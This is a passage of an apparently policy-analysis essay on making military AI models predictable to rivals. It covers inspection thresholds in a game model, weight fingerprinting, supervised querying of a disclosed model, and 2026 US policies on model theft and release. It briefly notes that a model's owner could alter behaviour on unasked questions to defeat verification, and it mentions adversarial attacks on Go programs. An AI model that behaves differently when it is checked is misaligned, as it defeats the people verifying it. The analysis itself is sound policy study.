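The stand-down game shows how little room there can be between the two conditions. Suppose inspectors catch a swapped system with probability τ, and the other side hedges when they do. Exploiting then yields 150(1 − τ) on average and reciprocating yields 25, so the inspectors have to catch at least 83 percent of swaps. Now suppose complete inspection would make a surprise attack worth 28 to the inspecting side, and partial inspection proportionally less. The inspecting side would prefer attacking to its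 peaceful payoff of 25 once τ passed 89 percent. Any τ between 83 and 89 percent therefore satisfies both conditions. If complete inspection made an attack worth 40, the upper limit would fall to 62.5 percent and no τ would satisfy both.

Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They attribute this to fear that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Another explanation is that Iraq wanted to keep Iran guessing. American intelligence needed the inspectors, because it had learned of much of the hidden programme only when Saddam's son-in-law happened to defect.

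Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited their battleships, and Coe and Vaynman think this worked because each could check the others by espionage. A stolen copy might serve the same purpose. If a state knows that its rival has copied its use-of-force model and decides to tolerate the theft, the rival can check the state's intentions without inspectors. The state would have to store the submarine model separately.

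### Proving that the disclosed model is the real one

Weapons inspectors can usually rely on physical measurements, but no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will do harm. Methods for working out what happens inside a neural network aren't yet reliable enough to settle an argument between experts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example of how measurement has helped missile inspectors. The Soviet-designed SS-20 and SS-25 looked the same from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

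Disclosure for the sake of predictability requires less than this. The rival can run the model, so it doesn't need to understand it, but it does need to know that the naval staff uses the same one. A state could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. Inspectors could check that the file on the staff's server gave the same number. They would also have to check the model's instructions and confirm that nobody was consulting a second server, and each check would show them more of the headquarters.

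A state could let its rival's analysts question its model under supervision instead of giving the model away. In the stand-down game, the simulator relies on a system that exploits less than 20 percent of the time. If the answers are independent and each has the same odds of being peaceful as the real decision, 14 peaceful answers in a row are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 20 percent. Fourteen answers would be of little use to someone looking for a weakness, since the attacks on Go programs took an enormous number of practice games.

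The analysts might not like the arrangement, because by asking about a blockade they would reveal to the owner that they were considering one. The owner could also still change how the model behaves on questions they don't ask, which is the problem Duclaux and colleagues identified.

Publishing the rules for using force gives away much less than disclosing the model. A rule such as "no missile strike unless the other side fires first" reveals nothing about submarines, and anyone can read it. Hickey proposes measures of this sort, including red lines for military competition and agreed ways of sharing information, drawing on the treaty that banned the SS-20. But a published rule is only a promise, and the rival can test it only by watching real confrontations over many years. The rule would be most believable where the state would gain little by breaking it, which is also where the rival needs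 it least.

### What governments did in 2026

American policy in 2026 dealt mainly with theft. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House committee advanced a bill in April that would publicly list those responsible for extracting American models and allow sanctions against them. A day later, the White House promised in a memorandum to share information with companies and coordinate defences. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a proposal for the federal standards agency to write guidance against distillation, which one of the bill's sponsors said rewards stealing over innovation. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should take responsibility for the security of AI laboratories instead of leaving it to the companies.

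These measures are mainly meant to prevent the loss of a technological lead. If they make American systems harder to copy, they will also make them harder to predict as a side effect.

Staggered release is a second policy. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order of 2 June, lets companies voluntarily give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their ability in cyber operations. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Elbaum goes further, proposing exclusive early access for the Pentagon and liaison officers inside the companies to spot breakthroughs.

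A 30-day head start over the public release would do little to prevent simulation. If certification for a classified network takes a year, a rival could query the public version for months before any commander used the military one. A longer head start would help only if it lasted longer than certification.

The White House had no plans to publish the framework for these reviews, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could also hinder the disclosure of a commercially built model to a rival, though that doesn't seem to be its purpose.

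NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, comes closest to addressing this subject. It requires national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines all four qualities from the owner's point of view. Reliability, for instance, means performing as required without failure. The memorandum doesn't discuss that these qualities would also make a system easier for a thief to forecast. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may go further.

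Some of the memorandum's orders could still affect simulation. Agencies are to set up shared exchanges of data and models, accessible from several secure networks, which would give spies more places to look. Agencies must also develop standard tests, including some for "conformity verification". If that means checking that a fielded system matches the approved version, the same methods might one day help convince a rival of the same thing.

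The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security AI, if Congress pays for it. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, supports the range because military planning systems "fail quietly" and the failure appears only in a crisis. He discloses that he is an executive at a company that sells such systems. Testers at the range could also train an opponent against each model, as researchers did with the Go programs, and measure how much a thief would gain from a copy, although the memorandum doesn't call for this.

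Proposed confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits on weapons, would do somewhat more for predictability. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from it. They point to a 2020 proposal by Horowitz and others for leading AI states to be more open about military research. That openness would show a rival what kinds of system a state is building, but not how one of them would respond to a blockade. The agreement that Trump and Xi reached in November has a similar limit, because putting a person between the model's advice and the decision makes a copy of the model less useful without making that person's choice any easier to foresee.
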